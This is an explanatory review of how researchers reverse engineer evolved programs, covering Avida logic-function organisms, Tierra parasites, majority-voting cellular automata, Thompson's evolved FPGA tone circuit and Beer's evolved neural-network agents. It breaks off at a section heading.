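# Reverse engineering evolved programs: how researchers work out what a digital organism computes and why

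## Digital organisms and what it takes to explain one

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, mutates and undergoes selection. The term also covers simulated agents whose controllers, often small artificial brains, evolved in a similar way. Biologists use digital organisms for evolution experiments that would take years with bacteria, and computer scientists use them to find programs that are hard to write by hand. Since mutation and selection produce the code, nobody knows at the outset how it works. Reverse engineering a digital organism means working that out from its code, its behaviour and the record of its ancestors.

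Much of this research uses the software Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started in 1993. Adami had tried to get programs in an earlier system, Thomas Ray's Tierra, to evolve solutions to simple mathematical problems, and had found Tierra limited as an experimental tool. Ofria and Wilke describe this history and Avida's design in *Avida*.

### The Avida organism

An Avida organism consists of a genome and a virtual processor that runs it. The genome is a circular sequence of simple instructions, usually between 50 and 1,000 of them, drawn from a set of 26. After the last instruction, the processor continues with the first. The processor has three registers, AX, BX and CX, which each hold one 32-bit number, and two stacks, which each hold ten more in the default version that Bryson and Ofria (2013) describe in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU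 Instruction Set Architectures*. Four pointers, called heads, mark positions in memory: the instruction now running, the place to copy from, the place to copy to, and a destination for jumps.

Instructions have no arguments in the ordinary sense. Three "no-operation" instructions, nop-A, nop-B and nop-C, do nothing alone but can alter the instruction before them. For example, inc adds one to BX by default, but inc followed by nop-A adds one to AX. Runs of nops also serve as labels. A jump looks for a matching label rather than a numbered position, so an insertion elsewhere in the genome doesn't necessarily make it land in the wrong place.

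A digital organism reproduces by running its own copying code. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues began their experiments with a 50-instruction ancestor that could only reproduce. Most of its genome was filler, and a short loop at the end did the copying. One instruction marks the start of the loop. The next, h-copy, copies a single instruction into the memory set aside for the offspring. The processor then checks whether the instructions just copied match the label at the end of the genome. If they don't, it skips the dividing instruction, h-divide, and jumps back to the start of the loop. If they do, h-divide runs and the offspring separates from its parent.

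Copying is imperfect. Occasionally a random instruction replaces the correct one, or the copy lacks an instruction or has an extra one. Most of these mutations are harmful or make no difference, and a small fraction help.

Besides copying itself faster, an organism in Avida can gain an advantage by computing logic functions. Avida supplies random 32-bit numbers, and whenever the organism outputs a number, Avida checks whether it matches any of nine logic functions of the organism's recent inputs. The functions work bit by bit, and all 32 bits must be right. A correct answer earns the organism extra processing time, once per function per lifetime.

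| Function | Output bit is 1 when | Fewest nand instructions needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
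| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 5 | 32 |

The reward is 2 to the power of the number in the third column. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operator, so an organism has to build every other function from nands and the instructions that move numbers around. Rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets a factor of 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million. Lenski and colleagues define fitness as the product of these rewards and the organism's replication efficiency, which is its genome length divided by the number of instructions it executes in a life cycle.

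Avida checks only a program's output and leaves the method entirely to evolution, so researchers have to reverse engineer the program to learn how it works.

### Twelve instructions that perform NAND

The smallest genome that performs NAND has 12 instructions, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017). In *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (2022), Fortuna draws the last steps in the life of an organism of this size. The drawing shows five instructions: swap, nand, h-copy, IO and h-divide. If the two 32-bit input numbers have a 1 and a 0 at the same position, NAND outputs a 1 at that position.

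| Instruction | Effect | Bit in BX | Bit in CX |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | the two inputs are in BX and CX | 1 | 0 |
| swap | exchanges BX and CX | 0 | 1 |
| nand | puts BX NAND CX into BX | 1 | 1 |
| h-copy | copies one instruction to the offspring | 1 | 1 |
| IO | outputs BX, then puts a new input there | new input | 1 |
| h-divide | releases the offspring | new input | 1 |

The output bit is 1, which is correct for inputs 1 and 0. At a position where both numbers have a 1, the swap leaves both bits at 1, nand puts a 0 in BX, and IO outputs that 0. The instructions act on all 32 positions at once, and the organism receives its reward.

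The order of its inputs doesn't affect NAND's result, but the swap is useful if the instructions run in a loop. In so short a genome they almost certainly do, because h-copy moves one instruction at a time and must run twelve times to copy the genome. IO puts each new number into BX, but nand needs a number in CX as well. In a loop of swap, nand and IO, the swap moves the newest input into CX and the previous one back to BX, and nand combines them. Working through the loop by hand shows that from the third output onward, every output is the NAND of the last two inputs.

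### Three questions in one

Asking what a digital organism computes and why involves separate questions about its function, mechanism and history. These questions require different evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Describing what a digital organism computes means listing its logic functions, which make up its phenotype, and the conditions under which the list holds. Researchers find these functions by running the organism alone, with mutation switched off, and checking its outputs. A program with a loop may run for a very long time before it reproduces, so Fortuna and colleagues stopped each of their 100-instruction organisms after 2,000 steps and counted those that had not reproduced by then as unable to. The inputs also need to be specified, because some instructions compare two registers and skip the next instruction depending on the result, so different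 input numbers can send the same genome down different paths. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) records the functions of one genome under eight different input sequences. It performed one set of functions with six of them, another set with the seventh, and no logic functions with the eighth.

An explanation of an organism's mechanism identifies the instructions that take part, the order in which they run and the values that pass between them, and it correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes one of them. Two organisms can compute the same function by different mechanisms, and nobody can tell which mechanism each one uses from its inputs and outputs alone. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to the Avida Digital Life Platform* describes two ways to perform NOT, either by nanding a number with itself or by negating it and subtracting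 one. The second way flips every bit because of how computers store negative numbers. For example, 5 becomes −5 and then −6, whose bits are those of 5 flipped.

Two tools recur in work on mechanism. An execution trace records each instruction run and the contents of registers and memory at each step, like the table for NAND above. A knockout replaces one instruction with a special null instruction to show what the organism can no longer do without the original. Deleting the instruction would shift everything behind it, and an ordinary nop might alter the effect of a neighbouring instruction. In the NAND loop, knocking out nand makes the loop output old inputs unchanged, which earns no reward. Knocking out swap prevents any input from reaching CX, so the organism again loses NAND. Both knockouts have the same result, so the trace is needed to see that nand does the logic and swap carries a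 number to where the logic happens.

A mechanism's history consists of the mutations that produced it, their order, and how selection acted on each. The evidence is the line of descent, the unbroken chain of ancestors from the first organism to the one under study, which Avida can record in full. One such line, in Lenski and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* (2003), includes the origin of NAND. At the seventeenth step from the ancestor, a mutation turned a nop-C into a nand, and fitness doubled, as the reward table predicts. The nand would have been useless without IO instructions, but the genome already had three, from steps 5, 6 and 16. None of the three had given the organism a rewarded function when it arrived, and fitness had barely changed. So selection for NAND explains why the nand instruction spread, and may well explain why some of the IO instructions stayed, but it can't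 explain why they were there to begin with.

The same supplement contains a program for EQU that the researchers wrote by hand. Its opening lines also compute NAND, but a nop-C after the second IO sends the second input straight to CX, so no swap is necessary. The program's function and mechanism are both completely clear, and it has no evolutionary history.

### Why evolved code is hard to read

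Evolved code lacks the specification, comments, and descriptive names that usually help a programmer understand someone else's code. It also has no errors that a compiler would catch because, as Ofria and Wilke point out, every sequence of Avida instructions is a legal program. This means junk looks the same as working code. A smaller obstacle is that researchers print genomes as strings of letters, and the meanings of the letters change from paper to paper. In Fortuna's drawing, u stands for nand, while in the table from Lenski and colleagues it stands for a search instruction.

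Much of a typical genome is inert. Some instructions never run, and others run without affecting any output. A neutral site is a position in the genome where a change does not affect fitness. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, made every possible single substitution in a genome and measured the share that did no damage. With 100 instructions and an alphabet of 26, each instruction can be replaced by any of 25 others, which gives 2,500 substitutions.

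Researchers can't safely ignore neutral sites, because some may be redundant, meaning that two or more parts can do the same job and removing one shows no effect. If a genome computes NAND in two separate places, either copy can be removed without loss, and a researcher who knocks out one instruction at a time could conclude that neither copy does anything. This is a case of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation or knockout depends on which others are present. Epistasis is common in Avida's language because a nop may do nothing after one instruction and redirect the result of another. Ofria and colleagues trace epistasis in the code directly to this design.

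Instructions also serve several functions at once. In one organism from *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, every instruction knockout that destroyed OR also destroyed EQU, so no part of the program was needed for OR alone. A human programmer would probably have written a separate routine for each function or a named routine that both could use.

Explaining one organism also does little to explain the next. Fortuna and colleagues found that two genomes with the same phenotype can differ at all 100 positions. They used a pattern-finding program to search genomes that shared a phenotype for common stretches of code that might reveal a common method, but found only one small motif, in the genomes with the simplest phenotypes.

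Finally, an evolved program can be hard to explain because it can rely on any regularity that held while it evolved, whether in its environment or in its own layout, and the code may show no sign of it. Ofria and colleagues describe a mild example from an earlier version of Avida, in which organisms had to measure their own length before copying themselves. The ancestor did this by searching for the label at its end. In most lineages, a shorter method replaced this one. The search found the copy loop instead, and the organism typically doubled the resulting number, which gives the right length as long as the copy loop is halfway along the genome. Someone reading the code would see a number being doubled, with nothing to connect it to length.

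### Entropy and mutual information

Knockouts reveal that a part matters, but not what it carries. For that, researchers borrow two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

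The same formula applies to a position in a genome. Its entropy is log₂ 26, about 4.7 bits, if all 26 instructions are equally likely there, and zero if selection permits only one. Ofria and colleagues use a cruder version of this idea, estimating the information in a genome as its length minus the number of neutral instructions. Redundancy makes that estimate unreliable because a backup copy counts as neutral.

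Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose someone in the next room tosses a fair coin and calls out the result, but the call is wrong one time in ten. There is 1 bit of uncertainty before the call and about 0.47 bits after it, so the call carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The result of a second coin, tossed independently, carries no information about the first.

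The measure is less intuitive for a NAND gate than for the caller. If the two input bits are fair coin flips, the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two inputs together account for all of it, but either input alone carries only 0.31 bits about the output. For XOR, the two inputs together carry one bit about the output, which determines it fully, but each input alone carries zero. Anyone who measures information one part at a time, in a genome or in an evolved network such as a Markov Brain (binary nodes connected by logic gates that the genome encodes), would conclude that neither input of an XOR is related to its output.

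## The 1990s: reading evolved machine code, cellular automata and circuits

Before Avida existed, Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, was analyzing programs that evolved in Tierra, the system that Adami later found too limited. Other teams soon tried to explain evolved systems that have no list of instructions to read, including grids of identical cells and a silicon chip.

### Tierra's parasites

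Tierra keeps all its organisms in one shared block of memory, which in most of Ray's runs held about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has its own virtual processor, and the processors take turns. An organism can write only to its own stretch of memory and the stretch it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how organisms find their way around this memory. As in Avida, jumps use patterns of nops. Ray called this addressing by template and modelled it on the way molecules find each other by matching shapes. Tierra has two nops, nop-0 and nop-1, and the processor searches outward for the nearest pattern complementary to the one after the jump. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, and if it finds nothing, the processor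 ignores the jump.

Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are nops that serve as templates. The organism measures itself by finding the template 1111 at its start and 1110 at its end, then subtracting one address from the other. It then reserves that much memory for its offspring and calls its copy routine, which has the template 1100. The routine copies the instructions one at a time and returns control to the main program, which releases the offspring.

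Organisms with only 45 instructions typically began to appear within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray read the code and showed how a single mutation can produce one. If the third nop of the copy routine's template changes, 1100 becomes 1110, which is the template for the end of the genome. The organism then finds its "end" too early, calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much, so its offspring has no copy routine.

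The short offspring can still reproduce if it has a suitable neighbour. It searches for the template 1100, finds none in its own genome, and continues the search in the neighbour's. Its processor then runs the neighbour's copy routine, but its registers still hold its own address and length, so the routine copies the offspring. Ray called it a parasite. The mutated parent must already have depended on a neighbour's copy routine, because the mutation destroyed the only 1100 in its genome.

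Ray checked this interpretation by growing the organisms in different combinations with mutation switched off. Parasites could not reproduce alone but could when the ancestor was present. The two populations then rose and fell in cycles, because parasites with no host within reach failed to reproduce and died.

He found several further types, some of which he could explain better than others.

| Organism | Instructions | How it reproduces |
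|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | runs its own copy routine |
| Parasite | 45 | runs a neighbour's copy routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | like the ancestor, but the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | like the first parasite, but can persist among resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | runs its own copy routine, and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | needs a similar organism just before it in memory |
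| Cheater | 27 | sits between two social organisms and captures the processor that passes between them |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor at 19 positions, and Ray traced its success to two changes. Its copy routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the program that called it. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after each reproduction, which overwrites the registers with its own address and length. A parasite's processor that enters this code therefore copies hyper-parasites for the rest of the parasite's life.

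Ray had no such explanation for resistance. He showed that 79-instruction hosts resist the first parasite and that a 51-instruction parasite can live among them. The second parasite descends directly from the first, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray concluded that it had "some way" round the resistance, but he didn't identify how the hosts resisted the first parasite or how the second got round that resistance. Hand analysis also covered only a tiny part of what Tierra produced, as its automatic archive collected more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes in several days.

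### The unrolled loop

Tierra's most intricate program came from a run of fifteen billion instructions that Ray had not followed in detail. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray prints the copy loop of an organism from the end of this run next to the ancestor's.

The ancestor executes ten instructions for every instruction it copies. One does the copying, one subtracts 1 from a counter of instructions left to copy, and two advance the addresses to read from and write to. The other six are overhead: a test for whether the counter has reached zero, a jump back to the start of the loop, and four nops. The evolved loop copies three instructions before it jumps back and executes 18 instructions per pass, or six per instruction copied. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

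Each pass of the evolved loop copies three instructions but lowers the counter by six. The loop subtracts 1 from the counter five times, then flips its last binary digit. Since the counter starts each pass as an even number, it is odd after five subtractions, and flipping its last digit from 1 to 0 subtracts 1 more.

The organism has 36 instructions, but outside the loop, before it reserves memory, it doubles its measured length to 72. It therefore reserves space for 72 instructions and starts the counter at 72. After twelve passes, the counter reaches zero and all 36 instructions have been copied. In this run, Tierra gave organisms processor time in proportion to the memory they occupied, so doubling the measured length gave the organism twice as much time. Someone could find the doubling from the code alone, but would need to know this rule to work out why it helps.

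Ray explained what the loop did and how it worked, but not how it evolved. He remarked that people wouldn't normally write code in this style, and wondered how random changes could have produced the loop when it seemed to need every component in place to work. Tierra's archive recorded the parent of each saved genotype, so it might have held an answer, but he didn't trace this organism's ancestors.

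Reading the code also changed Ray's view of an experiment with a different instruction set. Eight runs started from an 82-instruction ancestor under conditions that favoured small organisms, and ended with genomes of 23 to 43 instructions. Ray's *Complex Structures* (1995) reports that four of the eight final programs, including the two largest, had unrolled their loops. The 43-instruction program executed 3.33 instructions for each one it copied, while the 23-instruction programs needed about five. This was evidence against the obvious conclusion that the runs with larger genomes had got stuck.

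The 43-instruction program was the most efficient per instruction, but it also had the most to copy. It needed 143 processor cycles to reproduce, while a 24-instruction program with an unrolled loop from another run needed only 95. If every organism gets the same amount of processor time, the smaller program reproduces faster, so the lineage with the larger program may have been stuck after all.

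### Cellular automata that take a vote

Ray could read Tierran code because each instruction does one small job and the processor runs them in order. A cellular automaton is a row of simple cells that all update at once instead of one after another. Every cell applies the same rule to its own state and those of its neighbours.

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das evolved automata to decide whether a ring of 149 cells started with more ones or more zeros. If ones were in the majority, every cell had to become 1 within 298 steps, and otherwise every cell had to become 0. This is trivial for a program that can count, but each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. If every cell adopts the majority state in its neighbourhood, the ring freezes into blocks of ones and zeros.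 This rule never succeeded in tests on 10,000 random starting states.

A neighbourhood of seven cells has 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns. The genome is therefore a table of 128 bits, each giving the cell's next state for one pattern. The researchers ran evolution 300 times, each for 100 generations of 100 rule tables, and found three kinds of outcome.

| Strategy | Runs | Correct with 149 cells | Correct with 999 cells |
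|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer almost every time | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| Give one answer unless the row contains a large block of the opposite digit, then expand that block | 280 | about 65% | 50% |
| Compare the sizes of neighbouring blocks | 9 | 77–78% | 64–73% |

The percentages come from two example automata of each kind. Block expansion does better than chance because a run of seven or eight zeros, for instance, is more likely in a row with many zeros. In a long row, such a run will probably occur anyway, so it is weak evidence of the majority. The nine automata that compared blocks kept much of their accuracy in longer rows, and the researchers wanted to know how.

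An automaton's rule table completely determines its behaviour, but reading the table explains very little. Comparing two blocks takes many entries acting together over many steps, and Crutchfield and colleagues liken reading the table to studying the electrons in a pocket calculator to learn how it finds square roots. The method isn't clear from test scores either, even when they are broken down by type of row. Their best automaton was right on 81% of rows with a majority of zeros and 74% of rows with a majority of ones.

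### From cells to particles

The researchers looked for a description less detailed than the rule table but more detailed than the scores. They started with the patterns that fill large areas when successive rows are printed one below the other. In the best automaton, these were solid zeros, solid ones, and a checkerboard of the two. Each is a regular domain, which means the rule turns any stretch of the pattern into more of the same pattern, and the pattern can occur anywhere in the row.

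Domains are predictable, so the researchers filtered them out. They built a small machine that reads along a row and recognises which domain each cell belongs to. It colours cells within a domain white and cells on the boundary between two domains black. After the first few disorderly steps, the filtered picture contains only thin black lines on a white background. Each line traces a boundary moving at a constant speed, and the researchers called these boundaries particles.

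| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | zeros | ones | splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | ones | zeros | none |
| γ | zeros | checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| μ | checkerboard | ones | 1 cell right |
| δ | checkerboard | zeros | 3 cells left |
| η | ones | checkerboard | 3 cells right |

The catalogue also lists the collisions. When γ hits β, they become η, and when μ hits β, they become δ. When η and δ meet, they form a new β. When δ catches γ, both vanish and leave zeros, and when η catches μ, both vanish and leave ones.

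This is enough to work through a simple vote by hand. Suppose the row has settled into a block of 80 zeros followed by a block of 69 ones. The row is a ring, so it has one α, where zeros give way to ones, and one β, where ones give way to zeros. The α splits, and a checkerboard spreads from that point at one cell per step in each direction. After 69 steps, μ has crossed all the ones and hits β, with 11 zeros left on the other side. The collision produces δ, which moves left through the checkerboard and leaves zeros behind it. The checkerboard is 138 cells wide, and δ gains two cells per step on γ, so it catches γ after another 69 steps. The whole row is now zeros, the correct result, after 138 steps in total.

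The spreading checkerboard compares the lengths of two blocks, even though these lengths extend beyond any one cell's neighborhood. It reaches the end of the shorter block first, and the resulting collision lets the longer block take over. With more blocks, a local comparison may produce a new β instead of a final answer. If a block of W zeros and a block of B ones, similar in length, lie between two βs, the new β forms 2(B − W) cells to the right of the original α. The row then has B − W more ones than before (or fewer, if B − W is negative), which affects the next comparison over a larger distance.

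The particles also explain the automaton's mistakes. Sometimes the disorderly first steps change the majority. In one example, 48% of the cells started as ones, but after eight steps the solid blocks contained 65 ones and only 44 zeros, so the particles correctly identified the new majority but gave the wrong answer for the original row. In other cases the majority survives these steps, but small blocks of the majority digit lie scattered among larger blocks of the other digit and get cut off. This second kind of error happens more often in longer rows, which is why accuracy falls from 77.5% with 149 cells to 72.8% with 999.

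A second automaton used stripes instead of a checkerboard and did worse, with 64.1% on the longest rows. Its catalogue shows that this is because the two edges of the striped region approach the contest-ending boundary at different speeds, one cell per step and half a cell per step. In one test, this difference caused a block of 85 ones to lose to a block of 64 zeros.

### Predicting scores from particles

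An explanation in terms of particles could fit the pictures and still be wrong. To test it, Crutchfield and colleagues worked with Wim Hordijk on a model that contains no cells or rule table. The model starts with randomly placed particles, with each kind as common as it is in the automaton once the disorderly steps are over. It then moves them at the speeds in the catalogue, applies the listed collisions and records the final answer.

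They did this for the best automaton, which arose in generation 64, and for five of its ancestors.

| Generation | What was new | Measured accuracy | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | switches from all ones to all zeros for a few rows with very few ones | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | expands large blocks of zeros | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | usually compares blocks with the checkerboard instead | 59.5% | 60.1% |
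| 18 | β stands still instead of drifting to the right | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | no longer expands blocks | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | turns too much of the row into ones less often | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The largest error, in generation 18, occurs because that automaton sometimes produces another long-lasting pattern that the catalogue leaves out. The close agreement elsewhere is good evidence that collisions between particles determine the vote. It is weaker evidence about the first few steps, because the model takes the starting mix of particles as given. The comparison also uses average accuracy, so errors on individual rows could partly cancel out.

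The researchers also traced the checkerboard through the automaton's ancestors. It already appeared in generation 8, where they removed it by changing either or both of the two table entries that maintain it. Accuracy stayed at 50%, so the checkerboard had no use yet. When they suppressed it in generation 17, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 54%. An existing, useless pattern had become useful, which biologists call exaptation. Someone who saw only the final automaton might have assumed that the checkerboard first spread because it helped to compare blocks.

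The method has limits. It suits automata whose domains are easy to find, and in this case most of them were visible to the eye. The catalogue omits collisions of three particles. Crutchfield and colleagues explained how the particles compute but said much less about how the genome makes them. They traced the checkerboard to two entries in the table, but gave no similar account of how the other entries produce each particle's speed.

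### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The rule table determines everything a cellular automaton does, but Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit whose design didn't fully determine its behaviour. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells. Loading new data into the chip's memory changes what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from.

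In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 × 10 cells. A genome of 1,800 bits set the cells' functions and connections. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A computer loaded each of 50 genomes onto the real chip in turn, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

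The task would be easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any external parts that could measure time. A logic cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Chip designers normally follow rules that ensure each cell settles to a clear 0 or 1 before its inputs change again. These rules weren't imposed on the evolving circuits, and the final one was full of feedback loops.

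Thompson first traced the wires and removed every cell and connection that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. Then he looked for cells he could fix at a constant value, which has much the same effect as a knockout. A program picked a cell at random, fixed it at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit. If performance dropped, the program restored the cell; otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another.

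Because earlier cells stayed fixed, the search also tested combinations of cells. In one corner of the grid, fixing any single cell did too little harm for the test to detect, but fixing all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson checked these cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for brief errors in the output.

A few of the cells that Thompson couldn't hold constant without harming the circuit's performance had no connected path to the output. According to the wiring diagram, they could not affect it, yet holding them constant occasionally made the output jump briefly to the wrong value. Thompson suspected that they affected neighbouring cells physically, by some route other than the wires.

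Warming or cooling the chip also shifted the frequencies that Thompson's circuit distinguished, though it could still tell tones apart. An ordinary digital circuit usually works unchanged until it gets too hot or too cold, and then fails. The same genome performed worse on another chip of the same model, so part of the mechanism had to lie in the physical properties of the chip on which it had evolved.

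### The missing timer

Layzell (1998) points out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA, and he designed a separate test platform for research on evolved hardware. To observe an internal signal in the tone circuit, researchers had to route it to one of the chip's pins, and the extra connection sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working.

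Thompson and Paul Layzell had explained a good deal of the circuit by 1999. They first drew it as an ordinary logic circuit, although its feedback loops made that description unreliable. They labelled the three parts of the drawing A, B and C. The drawing showed that whenever the input is high, the loops in A and B break, and all their gates settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C holds the output steady.

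Each cycle of a tone has a high pulse and a low gap, and the pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit responds to the length of this pulse, even if it receives only one, and that the output changes within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. So the circuit distinguishes a long pulse from a short one after the pulse ends, although all three parts appear inactive during it.

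They therefore looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed at least one signal from every loop to the outside, and none of these signals changed. They also built a detector on the chip for electrical spikes too short to observe from outside, and it detected none. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, and so did a copy they built from separate chips.

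In the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it didn't use. This made it still less likely that signals travelling round the loops kept the time.

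The final circuit contains a similar oscillation. When the pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and B and C convert this difference into a steady output within about 100 nanoseconds. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this second stage in simulation. It depends on the exact delays in the connections from A to B and C, which also explains how cells with no path to the output can affect the circuit. Those cells all lie on or next to the route of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to holding the cells constant.

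They never found out how the length of the pulse affects the starting state of part A. They ruled out most of the possible explanations, including heating from the chip's own activity. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it. They could still assess whether the circuit might suddenly go wrong after working for a long time. Every high pulse returns its logic to the same fixed state, so errors are unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next.

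## 1995–2015: evolved neural controllers explained as dynamical systems

Thompson and Layzell made the most progress with the tone circuit when they followed how its activity changed after each pulse. From the mid-1990s, Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, developed this kind of explanation for simulated agents controlled by small evolved neural networks.

Beer argues that an agent's behaviour arises from constant interaction between its nervous system, body and environment, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. When the agent moves, its sensors receive new input, which alters its next movement. A researcher who looks for each neuron's function, such as detecting corners, may find that no neuron has one. Beer proposes using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time, to work out which states the system tends towards and how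 its inputs shift those tendencies.

### The network equation

Beer's agents run on continuous-time recurrent neural networks. Their connections can form loops, and their neurons change smoothly instead of switching from one step to the next. Each neuron i follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sᵢ | the neuron's state, a single number |
| dsᵢ/dt | how fast the state is changing |
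| τᵢ | the time constant: the larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds |
| −sᵢ | decay, which pulls the state back to zero if nothing else acts on it |
| wⱼᵢ | the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, negative if it inhibits |
| θⱼ | the bias, which sets how easily neuron j becomes active |
| gⱼ | the gain, which sets how sharply neuron j turns on |
| σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | an S-shaped function that turns any number into an output between 0 and 1 |
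| Iᵢ | input from outside the network, such as a sensor |

The genome sets each network's weights, biases, time constants and gains. With enough neurons, these networks can approximate any smooth pattern of change, so researchers who use them assume very little about how evolution will solve a task.

### One neuron with two resting states

A network's state space is the set of all states it can be in. For a single neuron it is just a line of numbers. Take a neuron with a time constant and gain of 1, a bias of −4, and a connection of strength 8 back to itself:

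ds/dt = −s + 8σ(s − 4) + I

With no input, the state stops changing at three values: about 0.17, exactly 4, and about 7.83. The outer two are attractors, meaning nearby states move towards them. The middle one is unstable, so a neuron that starts slightly below 4 falls to 0.17, and one that starts slightly above 4 rises to 7.83.

| Input I | Where the state comes to rest |
|---|---|
| −2 | −1.98 |
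| 0 | 0.17 or 7.83, depending on where it starts |
| 2 | 9.98 |

As the input rises from 0, the lower attractor and the unstable point approach each other. At an input of about 1.07 they merge and vanish, leaving only the upper attractor. Such a change in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the general condition for it, which for one neuron is that the self-connection multiplied by the slope of σ equals 1. The slope is never more than 1/4, so a neuron needs a self-connection stronger than 4 to have two attractors. Networks of two or more neurons can also have limit cycles, which are closed loops of states that the network repeats.

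If the neuron is resting at 0.17 and receives an input of 2, its state takes about three units of time to climb past 4. If the input stops before then, the state falls back to 0.17; if it stops later, the state settles at 7.83. The neuron therefore distinguishes long pulses from short ones, as Thompson's circuit did, and stores the result, although it contains no clock or counter. Explaining this requires both the neuron's parameters and its state when the pulse ends.

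### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Beer's most detailed analysis, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), concerns an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent is a disc 30 units wide that can move only left and right. Seven rays point upward from it, spread over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger the closer the object is.

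The seven sensory neurons all connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's speed. The left and right halves of the network are mirror images.

Circles were 30 units wide and diamonds about 42.4. Agents scored higher for ending each of 24 trials close to a circle or far from a diamond. Seven of Beer's 14 evolution experiments produced agents that scored above 90%, and he analyzed the best one. It scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones with random starting positions. Some failures were unavoidable. When a diamond starts exactly above the agent, both halves of the network receive equal signals, so the agent can't move to either side.

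The agent first moves underneath any object and then scans back and forth across it. The scans shrink until the agent is centred under a circle, but with a diamond the agent pauses partway through a scan and then moves away. To find out which features the agent responds to, Beer removed the diamond's corners in every combination. A single left or right corner was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner facing the agent made little difference. Further tests with ellipses, wedges and flat lines confirmed that width mattered most. The agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units.

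These tests also showed that the agent often caught objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided both narrower and wider ones. During evolution, the agent had encountered only full circles and full diamonds, so selection had never acted on its response to anything in between.

### Taking the agent and its environment apart

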